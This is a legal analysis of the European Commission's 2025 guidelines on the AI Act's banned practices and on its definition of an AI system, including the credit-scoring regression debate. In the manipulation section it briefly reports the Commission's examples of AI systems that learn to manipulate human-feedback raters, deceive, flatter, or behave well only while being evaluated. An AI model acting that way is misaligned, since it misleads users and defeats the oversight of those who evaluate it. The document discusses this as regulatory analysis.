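# The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act's banned practices and on what counts as an AI system

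## What the guidelines are and what legal force they have

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Two of its central parts began to apply on 2 February 2025. Article 3(1) defines an "AI system", which determines what the Act covers, and Article 5 lists the practices it bans. Within four days the European Commission, the EU's executive, had published an interpretation of each. The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), or "prohibitions guidelines", cover Article 5. The much shorter *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), or "definition guidelines", cover Article 3(1).

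The Act sorts AI into four levels of risk. Article 5 prohibits practices whose risk is unacceptable. High-risk systems are legal but must meet strict requirements. For systems with a transparency risk, such as chatbots, the Act requires that people be informed, and it leaves everything else to voluntary codes of conduct. The top two levels are closely related. Software that reads emotions is illegal in most workplaces and high-risk elsewhere, and most systems that fall under an exception to a ban are classed as high-risk. A particular use of a high-risk system is also prohibited if it meets all the conditions of a ban.

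Article 5(1) originally held eight bans:

| Point | Practice | What the ban covers |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Harmful manipulation | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm |
| (b) | Exploitation of vulnerabilities | The same distortion and harm, by way of a person's age, disability or social or economic situation |
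| (c) | Social scoring | Rating people by behaviour or characteristics, with unfavourable treatment that is unrelated in context, unjustified or disproportionate |
| (d) | Crime prediction | Predicting that a person will offend solely from profiling or personality traits |
| (e) | Face scraping | Building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage |
| (f) | Emotion recognition | Inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
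| (g) | Biometric categorisation | Sorting individuals by biometric data to infer race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation |
| (h) | Real-time remote biometric identification | Law enforcement use in publicly accessible spaces, except to find certain victims or suspects or to prevent certain threats |

### From consultation to adoption

Article 96 of the Act obliges the Commission to write both texts. Its AI Office first held a consultation, which ran from 13 November to 11 December 2024 and only in English, according to the questionnaire that ECNL (2025), a European civil society organisation, filled in. The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, analysed the replies under contract to the Commission. According to its *Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025), 321 respondents were based in the EU, about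 84% of the total, so there were roughly 380 in all. Industry organisations, AI providers and deployers supplied 47.2% of the replies, civil society organisations 14.1%, academia 10.7%, public authorities 8.1% and citizens 5.7%. CEPS calls this distribution skewed towards industry and away from the people whom AI systems affect.

Many respondents feared that the definition would cover traditional software, and they wanted clearer definitions of "autonomy", "adaptiveness" and "inference". On the bans, they asked where manipulation begins and how much harm is "significant", and they wanted examples, above all for marketing. CAIDP Europe, a civil society group, wanted the Commission to cover private companies explicitly, to recognise "dark patterns" (interface designs that steer users against their interests) as manipulative, and to separate the duties that come with selling a system from those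 that come with using it. It also asked for language that does not attribute personality to AI systems. The Commission did little to meet this last request. In the prohibitions guidelines, it writes that the objective of distorting someone's behaviour may belong to the provider, the deployer or the system itself.

On 4 February 2025 the Commission issued the prohibitions guidelines as a draft. In its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2025), document C(2025) 884 final, it explained that translation would take time and that the guidelines would apply only once it had formally adopted them in all languages. It gave no date for adoption, and SCL's *European Commission publishes draft guidelines on AI system definition* noted the same about the companion text. Adoption took almost six months, during which the bans were already binding and companies had a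 draft to help interpret them. The final definition guidelines are dated 29 July 2025 and numbered C(2025) 5053 final, and the Commission states in them that it adopted the two texts in parallel. *Prohibited practices*, an overview by the Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator, gives the same date for the prohibitions guidelines in all official languages.

When the European Commission launched the consultation, it presented the guidelines as help for authorities and companies ahead of 2 February. The guidelines arrived two days after that date. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) noted the delay but welcomed the text for the legal certainty it brings, including on general concepts such as "provider" that matter well beyond Article 5. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* describes the prohibitions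 guidelines as "well over 100 pages long". The definition guidelines were less well received. The Irish law firm Matheson complained in *EU Commission publishes Guidelines on definition of an “AI system”* that businesses did not get the certainty they had hoped for, because the Commission stayed so close to the elements of Article 3(1).

The Commission writes in the guidelines that no list of AI systems could be exhaustive and that nobody should apply the definition mechanically. It describes the prohibitions guidelines as a first interpretation, which it will revisit as cases and judgments accumulate and technology changes. That is a reasonable position for a regulator in the first week of a new law, but it is less helpful to a company that has to decide now whether to launch a product.

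### What "non-binding" means in practice

Both sets of guidelines are non-binding, and the Commission states in both that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Departing from the guidelines therefore cannot lead to a fine unless it also breaches Article 5. A product that resembles one of the permitted examples may still be prohibited, because the Commission calls its examples indicative and requires every case to be assessed individually.

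Non-binding texts have legal effects in EU law, which differ by addressee. The leading case for national courts is *Grimaldi* (C-322/88, 1989), which concerned Commission recommendations on occupational diseases. The Court of Justice held that such recommendations create no enforceable rights for individuals, but that national courts must take them into consideration, in particular where they supplement binding EU provisions. The AI Act guidelines are not formal recommendations, so this duty applies to them only by analogy, but the analogy is close because the legislature ordered the Commission to write them.

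National authorities have more freedom to depart from the guidelines. In *Expedia* (C-226/11, 2012), the Court of Justice held that a national competition authority may take a Commission notice into account but need not follow it. The French authority could therefore penalise an agreement between companies whose market shares lay below the notice's thresholds, if the agreement appreciably restricted competition. By that logic, a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the AI Act's rules on AI systems, may read Article 5 more strictly or more leniently than the Commission does. The Commission asks authorities only to draw "inspiration" from the prohibitions guidelines.

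In practice, the guidelines are likely to have more influence than their formal status suggests. The law firm Paul, Weiss, in *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, expects authorities and courts to find them persuasive. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur already bases its public overview of the bans on them, including the examples. Such second-hand use can introduce errors. For the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, the regulator's list of conditions repeats the one for manipulation and omits the vulnerabilities.

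The guidelines may bind the Commission more than anyone else. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (C-189/02 P, 2005), a case about the Commission's guidelines on cartel fines, the Court of Justice held that an institution limits its own discretion when it publishes rules of conduct. If it departs from them without good reason, it risks breaching the principles of equal treatment or legitimate expectations. Under the AI Act, a national authority that finds a risky system with effects beyond its borders must inform the Commission and the other authorities, and the Commission decides under the Union safeguard procedure whether the system constitutes a prohibited practice. A company whose system is under review could hold the Commission to its published interpretation.

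That argument may have limited force. Setting a fine involves discretion, but the meaning of Article 5 is a question of law, on which the Court of Justice owes the Commission's opinion no deference. The Commission has also reserved the right to amend or withdraw the guidelines. The company's best claim is probably to an explanation of why its case differs from the published example.

### Narrow bans and a high level of protection

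In paragraph 57 of the prohibitions guidelines, the Commission calls for a narrow reading of the bans' scope, because violations interfere most with the freedoms of others and carry the highest fines. This rule could decide many borderline cases, but the Commission does not follow it consistently. The reason based on fines is familiar from criminal law, where people should be able to foresee what will bring a heavy penalty. The reason based on freedoms is odd, because greater damage to other people's freedoms would ordinarily support a broad reading of a ban.

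In paragraph 93, the Commission departs from the narrow reading of the bans in paragraph 57. It relies on the Act's aim of "a high level of protection" and on Article 191(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a provision on environmental policy, to conclude that anyone judging whether harm is significant should count systemic and indirect effects as well as immediate ones. One could reconcile the two paragraphs by applying the narrow reading to the kinds of practice and the broad one to the harm they do, but a broad view of harm would still widen the manipulation ban, because significant harm is one of its conditions. The Commission also reads other terms broadly, interpreting "use" to include misuse nobody could have foreseen and calling for a wide concept of "emotion" in the emotion recognition ban. Only the Court of Justice can settle whether a defendant citing paragraph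 57 or a complainant citing paragraph 93 has the better argument.

### Who the bans address

Article 5 applies to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal non-professional purposes. A company that builds a system and then uses it is both. The Act also applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU.

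Most of the bans attach to three acts:

- **Placing on the market** is the first supply of a system in the EU in the course of business, paid or free. Access through a cloud service or a programming interface counts.
- **Putting into service** is supply to a deployer for first use, or a provider's own first use. A public authority that builds a tool in-house to predict benefit fraud puts it into service when it deploys it.
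- **Use** covers any deployment at any later point in a system's life, including its integration into a larger process.

Unlike the other bans, the ban on real-time remote biometric identification, the recognition of people at a distance as they pass a camera, covers only use. A company may therefore sell such a system in the EU without breaching Article 5, though the rules for high-risk systems apply. Under the other bans, a contract cannot transfer responsibility, so an employer who uses AI to read workers' emotions breaks the law even if the supplier's terms forbade it.

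How the Act applies to own use is harder to settle for AI developers who run systems internally before, or instead of, releasing them. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) supports a reading under which a developer comes within the Act by making an internal system available for its own use in the EU, but treats the Act's application to internal deployment as an open question. The prohibitions guidelines also lend this reading some support, since the Commission interprets "putting into service" to include in-house development and deployment.

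### General-purpose systems

The bans also apply to general-purpose systems, whose providers often cannot know what a customer will do with them. The European Commission goes furthest beyond the wording of Article 5 on this point. It reads "placing on the market" as implying a duty not to release a system that is reasonably likely to behave, or to be directly used, in a prohibited way. Providers should build in effective and verifiable safeguards against reasonably foreseeable misuse, as far as these are feasible and proportionate, and exclude prohibited uses in their terms. For a chatbot that might manipulate people into serious harm, the Commission lists safe design, technical safeguards, restrictions on use, transparency and user control. Deployers must not bypass the safeguards.

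The Commission expects less of providers where a ban depends on a specific purpose, as with points (d) to (h). The provider of a general-purpose model that can recognise emotions may not know whether a customer works in a hospital or a call centre. It may be able to do little more than give clear instructions and set contract terms, but it must act once it learns of a particular misuse. The Commission adds that checks for misuse should not turn into general monitoring of customers. All this is a plausible reading of the Act, but a provider facing a fine could fairly argue that Article 5 does not list these duties.

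### What falls outside the Act

The Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of who sells or uses them. A private contractor that runs live facial recognition for an intelligence agency is therefore outside the Act. If the police later use the same system for law enforcement, the Act applies. It also applies from the outset to a product sold for both purposes. Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies, have no exemption.

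The Act excludes research on a system before it reaches the market or enters service, and it excludes systems that serve only scientific research. A developer may therefore experiment with manipulative techniques in the laboratory. These exclusions do not cover testing in real-world conditions. In the Commission's example, a town that tries out facial recognition on volunteers in the streets during carnival must comply with the Act unless it uses one of the special testing regimes. Open-source release exempts many systems from the Act, but not from its prohibitions.

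Individuals who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes have no deployer duties, but the Commission does not count criminal activity as "purely personal", even when nobody profits from it.

### Fines and enforcement

Breaches of Article 5 carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. EU institutions face fines of up to €1.5 million, and each member state decides whether its own public bodies can be fined at all. These provisions took effect on 2 August 2025, four days after the guidelines became final. In the preceding six months no authority could act, but in the Commission's view the bans already had direct effect, meaning that people could enforce them in national courts and ask for injunctions. Since August 2025 anyone with grounds to suspect a violation has also been able to complain to a market surveillance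 authority.

A year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any action under Article 5. It described responsibility for enforcement as highly scattered, with several authorities in a single country responsible for different bans. The lack of announced action is weak evidence that companies comply, since authorities had been able to impose fines for only six months. But it does mean that the Commission's interpretation had not been tested in enforcement during its first year.

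### The two bans of December 2026

By then the EU was already moving to change Article 5. Parliament and Council added two bans through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, part of the Digital Omnibus package, which have applied since 2 December 2026. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reproduces the wording. Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent to that generation or manipulation. Point (bb) covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, as defined in an existing EU directive. The fines are the same as for the original eight bans.

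The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* names "nudification" apps, which undress people in photographs, as a target. The text is also relevant to providers of general-purpose image generators. Kitson (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that providers may not market a system without adequate technical safeguards against such output, such as safe prompt design and abuse detection. The Commission had already asked general-purpose providers for similar measures in 2025. But point (ba) does not require significant harm. A realistic depiction of an identifiable person without their consent is enough.

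The typical user of such an app is a private individual, so the limits of the personal-use exclusion matter more here than for most of the older bans. If making the image is a crime under national law, the Commission's 2025 reading would deny that user the exclusion. It is uncertain whether the Commission will keep to that reading for the new bans because, according to the Latvian central bank's *Guidelines for the application of the requirements of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, the February 2025 guidelines do not cover them. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines. It opened a consultation on a draft as the bans took effect, and replies are due by 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

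## What counts as an AI system

The bans in Article 5 and the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and chatbots apply only to AI systems. Software that does not meet the definition in Article 3(1) is exempt from all of these rules, however much harm it does, although other laws, such as those on data protection, still apply. The European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* cite an early estimate of 85%. The definition matters most for sensitive uses such as lending, hiring and policing, where it can determine whether software faces strict rules under the Act or none.

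### The seven elements

At its core, Article 3(1) describes a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". In the definition guidelines, the Commission divides the full sentence into seven elements, one of which is optional:

| Element | Required? | The Commission's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Yes | Runs on hardware and software; quantum and even biological computers count |
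| Autonomy | Yes | Some independence from human control, even if a person types in the inputs |
| Adaptiveness | No | Learning while in use, which a system "may" but need not do |
| Objectives | Yes | Goals internal to the system, which developers state explicitly or which its behaviour implies |
| Inference | Yes | Working out how to generate outputs, by means of AI techniques |
| Outputs | Yes | Predictions, content, recommendations or decisions |
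| Influence on the environment | Yes | Outputs can affect physical objects or digital spaces |

The Commission distinguishes the phase of building a system from the phase of using it. A system can meet the definition even if some elements are present in only one phase.

Most of these elements exclude very little software. Every program is machine-based, every objective is either explicit or implicit, and the list of outputs is open-ended, as Villalobos-Quesada observed in *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System* in 2026. For autonomy, the Commission requires only "some reasonable degree" of independence. The law firm Linklaters objected in *EU – Guidance on “AI systems”* that most programs, including Microsoft Word, run by themselves once written.

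### Inference

The Commission calls inference indispensable to the definition of an AI system. Recital 12, the part of the Act's preamble that explains the definition, gives the word two meanings. One is the process of obtaining outputs, mostly while a system is in use. The other is the ability to derive models or algorithms from data, which applies mainly while the system is being built. A spam filter does both. Its developers train it on emails that people have labelled as spam or not spam, and it learns which features go with which label. Once in use, it applies those patterns to classify new emails.

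The Commission uses "inference" to refer mainly to the building phase, whereas in machine learning the word usually means running a finished model on new data. A model that stopped learning before its release and now only multiplies and adds can therefore still be an AI system, because it learned its parameters during training.

Two families of techniques qualify. The first is machine learning, which includes supervised learning from labelled examples, as in spam filters, and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data, such as groups of similar chemical compounds in drug discovery. It also includes self-supervised learning, as when a language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and reinforcement learning, as when a robot arm learns to grasp objects by trial and error. Deep learning, which uses layered neural networks, also counts.

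The second family consists of logic- and knowledge-based approaches. Human experts encode facts and rules, and the software draws conclusions from them about new cases. The Commission's example is an early medical expert system that diagnoses patients from their symptoms. This is hard to reconcile with recital 12, which excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons". The difference is presumably that an expert system's reasoning engine combines rules to reach conclusions nobody wrote down, while ordinary business software carries out fixed instructions. But the Commission does not specify how much combining a system must do to qualify as AI, and Linklaters notes that all computer programs use logic.

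### Systems outside the definition

The Commission also describes four kinds of system that fall outside the definition, some of them despite a narrow capacity to infer:

- Systems that improve mathematical optimisation, meaning that they speed up or approximate established calculations. One example is a machine learning model that approximates the physics of clouds so that a weather simulation runs faster.
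- Basic data processing, which follows fixed human instructions or merely describes data. An example is a database query for all customers who bought a certain product last month.
- Classical heuristics, which are problem-solving shortcuts that do not learn from data. The Commission mentions a chess program that uses minimax, a method of looking ahead through possible moves and replies.
- Simple prediction, where a basic statistical rule would perform as well. An example is forecasting tomorrow's temperature as the average of last week's.

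These exclusions overlap with the techniques that the Commission counts as AI. It lists "search and optimisation methods" among the logic- and knowledge-based approaches, yet it excludes minimax, which is a search method. The weather model uses machine learning and is excluded only because of its purpose, a test that Linklaters considers subjective. The test for simple prediction systems is performance, but Villalobos-Quesada points out that the Commission sets no threshold.

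### A logistic regression that scores loan applicants

Lenders commonly use logistic regression, a statistical method, to estimate how likely an applicant is to repay. The model multiplies features such as income and past late payments by weights, adds a constant, and converts the total, *z*, into a probability of default, 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). An algorithm sets the weights by finding the values that best fit the records of past borrowers, each labelled with whether the person defaulted.

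This counts as an AI system under the Commission's passage on machine learning. The model learns from labelled data, which fits the Commission's description of supervised learning, and it predicts something about a person. The Commission's examples include fraud detection systems trained on labelled transactions, and it does not restrict the type of model they use.

Paragraph 42, on optimisation, seems to point the other way. The Commission excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that speed up or stand in for "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". It says these models can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing, and that long-established use may indicate this. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex, in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system*, that a dispute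 between Commission departments over logistic regression in credit scoring had delayed the guidelines. A day later, Bertuzzi (2025) reported, in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system*, that the Commission had excluded the method, as banks had requested.

But the sentence also allows a narrower reading, in which the Commission excludes only systems that speed up the calculation of a regression, not the regression itself. Villalobos-Quesada considers this the likely meaning. In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties also concludes that logistic regression is covered when it is used for decisions about people, such as whether they are eligible for public benefits. It relies on paragraph 45, where the Commission explains that the excluded systems adjust themselves to compute more efficiently, not to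 change their decision-making models. By that reasoning, credit scoring is covered too, because fitting weights to borrowers' records changes the decision-making model. The Commission's examples also support this reading, since they concern weather simulations and satellite bandwidth rather than decisions about people.

The remark about many years of use fits the narrower reading badly. Logistic regression is decades old, while machine-learned approximations of cloud physics are fairly recent, so the remark makes more sense if it refers to regression itself. Under recital 12, the capacity to infer is also what goes beyond basic data processing, so it is hard to see how a model can infer without going beyond such processing.

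Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score. This does not settle whether a credit scoring system based on regression is an AI system, because the entry covers only systems that already meet the definition in Article 3(1), and it could still cover those that use other methods, such as neural networks, if regression were excluded. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) predicted that excluding regression could be "hugely impactful", since many scoring and underwriting systems would avoid the high-risk obligations. The drafting history is inconclusive, as an earlier Council draft named logistic regression as a machine learning technique but the final text does not.

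The narrower reading reconciles most of these passages, though not the remark about many years of use. It puts a tool that speeds up a calculation outside the definition, while a model that learns from data how to rank borrowers is inside. This reading is also closer to the Act, because recital 12 mentions machine learning without exempting its older methods. But paragraph 42 gives a lender a reasonable argument that such a model is outside the definition.

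### Two nearly identical scorecards

If paragraph 42 does exclude regression, whether a credit scorecard counts as an AI system may depend on details of how the lender built it. For *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, Poretschkin (2026) worked with Tabea Naeven at Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, to build two scorecards using logistic regression on the same public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. A scorecard sorts each feature into ranges, such as income bands, and assigns points to each range. For one scorecard, an algorithm set the ranges and selected the features. For the other, the researchers did both by hand and used regression only to fit the weights.

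Poretschkin graded the scorecards on a scale of inference from 0 to 4. At level 0, people write all the rules. At level 1, data determine the numbers in a fixed formula, and at level 2 they also select among predefined options. At level 3, the algorithm builds the model's structure from data, and at level 4 it also learns the features, as neural networks do. The automated scorecard reached level 3, which in Poretschkin's view clearly involves inference. The manual one reached level 1, where the Commission's text leaves open whether there is inference.

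Yet the two scorecards performed almost identically. Poretschkin measured how reliably each ranked people who defaulted as riskier than people who did not, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The automated scorecard scored 0.852 and the manual one 0.850. An applicant with two or more payments that were 30 to 59 days late lost 28 points on the first and 29 on the second. Two banks could therefore treat the same applicant the same way while only one had to follow the high-risk rules. A bank might leave the Act's scope by setting its ranges by hand, with almost no loss of accuracy. The exclusion for simple prediction would help the bank less, because a model that gave everyone the average default rate would score only 0.5.

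Poretschkin concludes that an assessment must cover the whole workflow, not only the final regression. This would rule out the argument that an automated scorecard is "just" a regression, but it would remain unclear whether a manual scorecard counts as an AI system.

### Criticism and defence

Civil society groups had expected this kind of gap. EDRi's *European Commission guidelines on the AI Act implementation must center human rights* presents an open letter in which 27 organisations and experts asked the Commission to confirm that comparatively simple systems fall within the definition. After the Commission published the guidelines, ICCL called their reasoning about many years of use "bizarre" and hoped that regulators would not follow it. The objection is sound, because a lender can deny someone a mortgage as effectively with an old scoring method as with a new one.

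Lawyers for business criticised the same boundary for different reasons. *How many neurons must a system compute* (2025), a post on Technology's Legal Edge, treats regression as excluded and compares it with a single neuron in a neural network. Since both multiply inputs by weights and add them up, the post argues that there is no technical reason to regulate large networks and exempt regression. It also objects that the definition still seems to cover any reasonably complex computing system, apart from some arbitrary exceptions. It proposes regulating systems according to how adaptable and autonomous they are. But a credit model that no longer learns and leaves the final decision to a loan officer would rank low on both scales, even though its score may determine who gets a loan.

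The best defence of the Commission is that the Act does not require a bright-line test. Recital 12 calls for flexibility, which supports the Commission's refusal to offer a mechanical test or an exhaustive list. A list of techniques in the Act's first draft had already failed, with critics objecting that it covered much conventional software. Linklaters criticises the guidelines but agrees that a bright-line test is impossible. It doubts that the uncertainty matters much, because the technology behind most heavily regulated uses will clearly be AI. Credit scoring is the obvious exception. The defence also fails for paragraph 49, where the Commission excludes "all" systems that a basic statistical rule can match, even though it disclaims such categorical rules elsewhere.

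### How practitioners apply the definition

Companies must usually make the first assessment themselves. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025) tested how 78 practitioners at a company with more than 100,000 employees used a web tool to classify AI systems. The researchers watched 11 of them work through one of their own projects, and the other 67 used the tool alone. The tool reduced the definition in Article 3(1) to three conditions, but the observed users often struggled to tell whether their system met the definition. Ten of the 11 answered a follow-up survey, and half of those ten felt confident using the tool without help.

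The definition was probably not the participants' biggest problem. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine mentioned the one about other EU product legislation. Schnitzer and colleagues collected their data before the guidelines appeared, so the study cannot show whether the Commission's text helps. They expect some uncertainty to remain, because the Commission excludes certain systems for their "limited capacity" to analyse patterns but does not define that term.

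### The Commission's position since 2025

The Commission has not revised its reading of the definition. In *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* (2025), it promised updates based on practical experience, but the final version of July keeps the sentences that ICCL criticised in February 2025. Two members of the European Parliament, Axel Voss and Svenja Hahn, had asked the Commission how the definition distinguishes AI systems from simple statistical procedures. According to Table.Media's *What is an AI system?* (2025), the Commission's answer left many questions open.

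The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) repeat the definition in Article 3(1) and refer readers to the 2025 guidelines for its interpretation. One example they give of a high-risk use is an AI system that turns a person's payment behaviour and income into a number representing their creditworthiness. Many ordinary scorecards would fit this description, but the passage on credit scoring does not mention regression and presupposes that the software is an AI system.

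A month later, DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) reported that financial firms still struggled to determine which of their systems qualify and where those systems' technical boundaries lie. The high-risk obligations for credit scoring will apply from 2 December 2027. The bans, including the one on social scoring, already apply to any scorecard that meets the definition.

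## Manipulation, exploitation of vulnerabilities and social scoring

The first three bans in Article 5(1) concern AI systems that steer people's behaviour or rate them. Advertisers and banks routinely do both legally, so most of the Commission's interpretation covers the conditions under which influence or scoring is prohibited.

### The conditions of the manipulation ban

Article 5(1)(a) applies only when all four of these conditions hold:

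1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one they would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person, another person or a group.

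A plausible causal link must also connect the technique to the distortion of behaviour, and that distortion to the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum counts this as a fifth condition because the Commission analyses it separately.

The Act does not define subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Before the Act was final, Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann (2023) warned in *Regulating AI* that the lack of definitions would make Article 5 hard to apply. The Commission now defines all three. Subliminal techniques influence people who are unaware of the influence, of how it works or of its effects. Examples include showing images too briefly to notice, hiding sounds under other sounds, distracting users from certain content and altering their sense of time. Purposefully manipulative techniques are designed to control behaviour in a way that undermines autonomy, or objectively aim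 to do so, usually by exploiting cognitive biases or psychological weaknesses. A technique can qualify even if the person notices it but cannot resist it. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people, as when a chatbot imitates a relative's voice to run a scam.

### Manipulation that nobody intended

In paragraph 69, the Commission writes that the ban also covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so", although the word "purposefully" suggests human intent. A system may pick up manipulative techniques from training data that contain many instances of them. It may also learn them through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of its answers to train it, because manipulating the raters can earn high ratings. Paragraph 73 extends the point to deception, which a system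 may learn simply because it improves performance on a task.

The Commission's boldest step in interpreting the ban is to apply it even when nobody intended to manipulate, and the Act supports this only in part. Article 5(1)(a) covers techniques that have the "effect" of distorting behaviour, so nobody has to intend the distortion. But "effect" appears in the ban's third condition, and the second still requires the technique to be "purposefully" manipulative. The Commission's answer is that the technique itself can have an objective aim, and that AI systems can pursue implicit objectives under Article 3(1). A defendant could reply that "purposefully" then excludes very little, and could cite the Commission's own rule that the bans should be read narrowly.

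In paragraph 67 of the guidelines, the Commission states that the ban does not require the provider, the deployer or the system to intend harm. Practitioners have nevertheless disagreed about intent. DLA Piper (2025) read the guidelines correctly, concluding that the ban requires no human intent to deceive, whereas Privacy World understood the Commission to require that the provider or deployer intend significant harm.

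Paragraph 73 also describes a system that learns to recognise when it is being evaluated, stops its undesired behaviour and resumes it afterwards. The Commission considers this particularly dangerous because it defeats human oversight, and says that such a system may be prohibited if it is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The guidelines do not explain how the example meets the other conditions. The system deceives its evaluators, so the distorted decision would presumably be the decision to release it, and the harm would fall on users. Article 5(1)(a) allows for this because it covers harm to "another person", although it is odd that a developer could be fined for a system that deceived the developer itself.

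The Commission makes two exceptions. "Merely incidental" manipulative behaviour does not count if the provider has taken appropriate measures where significant harm is reasonably likely. A generative system that accidentally produces false information (hallucinates) "may not" count as deceptive either, in particular if the provider has told users about the system's limitations and built in safeguards, and the system is neither intended for nor used in sensitive areas such as health, education or elections. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary is too generous to providers, because it requires only that they warn users about possible hallucinations.

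Both exceptions depend largely on precautions, which brings the ban close to a negligence rule. But the Commission does not explain how to distinguish incidental manipulation from manipulation learned in training. Flattery that a model learns as a by-product of human feedback could fit either description.

### Material distortion and the "average" person

Material distortion is a substantial effect on a person's behaviour that undermines their free choice. The Commission borrows its interpretation of this term from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, an EU consumer protection law. Under that directive, an authority must prove only that a practice was likely to affect an average consumer's decision, not that it changed anyone's decision. The Court of Justice has held that even accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it in a way that distorts its meaning.

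The test, as applied to the AI Act, is whether a technique is likely to impair the decisions of an "average" individual in the group it targets. Consumer law defines this person as reasonably well informed and observant, although the Court of Justice accepted in *Compass Banca* (C-646/22, 2024) that cognitive biases may impair their decisions. The test suits a television advertisement better than a chatbot that adapts to each user, so the Commission lets authorities consider the effect on a specific individual when influence is highly personalised.

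### Significant harm

The fourth condition, that the harm be significant, has no equivalent in consumer law, and many manipulative systems will escape the ban because they don't meet it. In paragraph 92, the Commission lists five considerations for deciding whether harm is significant: its severity, its context and cumulative effects, its scale and intensity, the vulnerability of the people affected, and its duration and reversibility. Deaths, serious injuries and the destruction of property qualify, as does encouraging people to harm themselves or commit crimes, but bruises and temporary discomfort do not.

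Respondents to a 2024 Dutch consultation found both "significant harm" and "material distortion" unclear, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced next steps on Guidance on Manipulative, Deceptive and Exploitative AI systems*. The Commission's list helps, but it gives no weights or thresholds. The Future of Privacy Forum still describes the bar as high and partly subjective.

The number of people affected is relevant under paragraph 92 of the guidelines, but paragraph 91 requires the effects on individuals to be material and significant in each case. Together, these passages suggest that scale can aggravate a serious harm, but that small harms do not become significant by affecting very many people. *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), an analysis by Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, criticises EU rules for focusing on identifiable individual harm. The Commission allows authorities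 to count wider social damage, but mainly as something that compounds harm to individuals.

Significant harm is also difficult to study. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) points out that researchers cannot ethically inflict real harm on participants. Its experiment therefore measures low-level harm as an indicator of larger risks, and separately measures how often a model uses manipulative cues. Providers and authorities face the same limit and will have to extrapolate from mild effects, complaints and incidents. The Commission's standard allows this because it requires sufficient indications that an effect is likely, not proof that it has occurred.

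### Lawful persuasion

In paragraphs 127 to 133, the Commission distinguishes manipulation from persuasion, which is open about its aims, relies on accurate information and leaves people free to choose. A company persuades customers if it analyses their emotions with their knowledge to support them better, but manipulates them if it secretly infers their emotions to offer higher prices when they are most likely to buy. A language-learning app may use subliminal techniques if users know about them and freely consent. Advertising is not manipulative in itself, and complying with data protection and consumer law makes a breach of the ban less likely.

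The Commission also describes persuasion as benefiting both parties, a standard that plenty of ordinary advertising would fail. This matters little in practice, because even covert manipulation is legal under Article 5(1)(a) unless significant harm is at least reasonably likely. One permitted example is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The Commission considers that the health benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort of quitting.

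### Well-being and companion chatbots

Paragraph 84 concerns a well-being chatbot whose provider wants to help users live healthily, but which exploits their individual vulnerabilities and encourages dangerous habits, such as exercising excessively without rest or water. The provider has placed it on the market, which satisfies the first condition. The Commission does not name the technique, but exploiting personal weaknesses fits its definition of manipulation, whatever the provider intended. The chatbot's effect meets the third condition, since users do things they would not otherwise have done. It is also reasonable to expect that some users will follow the advice and suffer harm, such as a heart attack. If the provider has not taken appropriate measures, the ban applies even before anyone is harmed.

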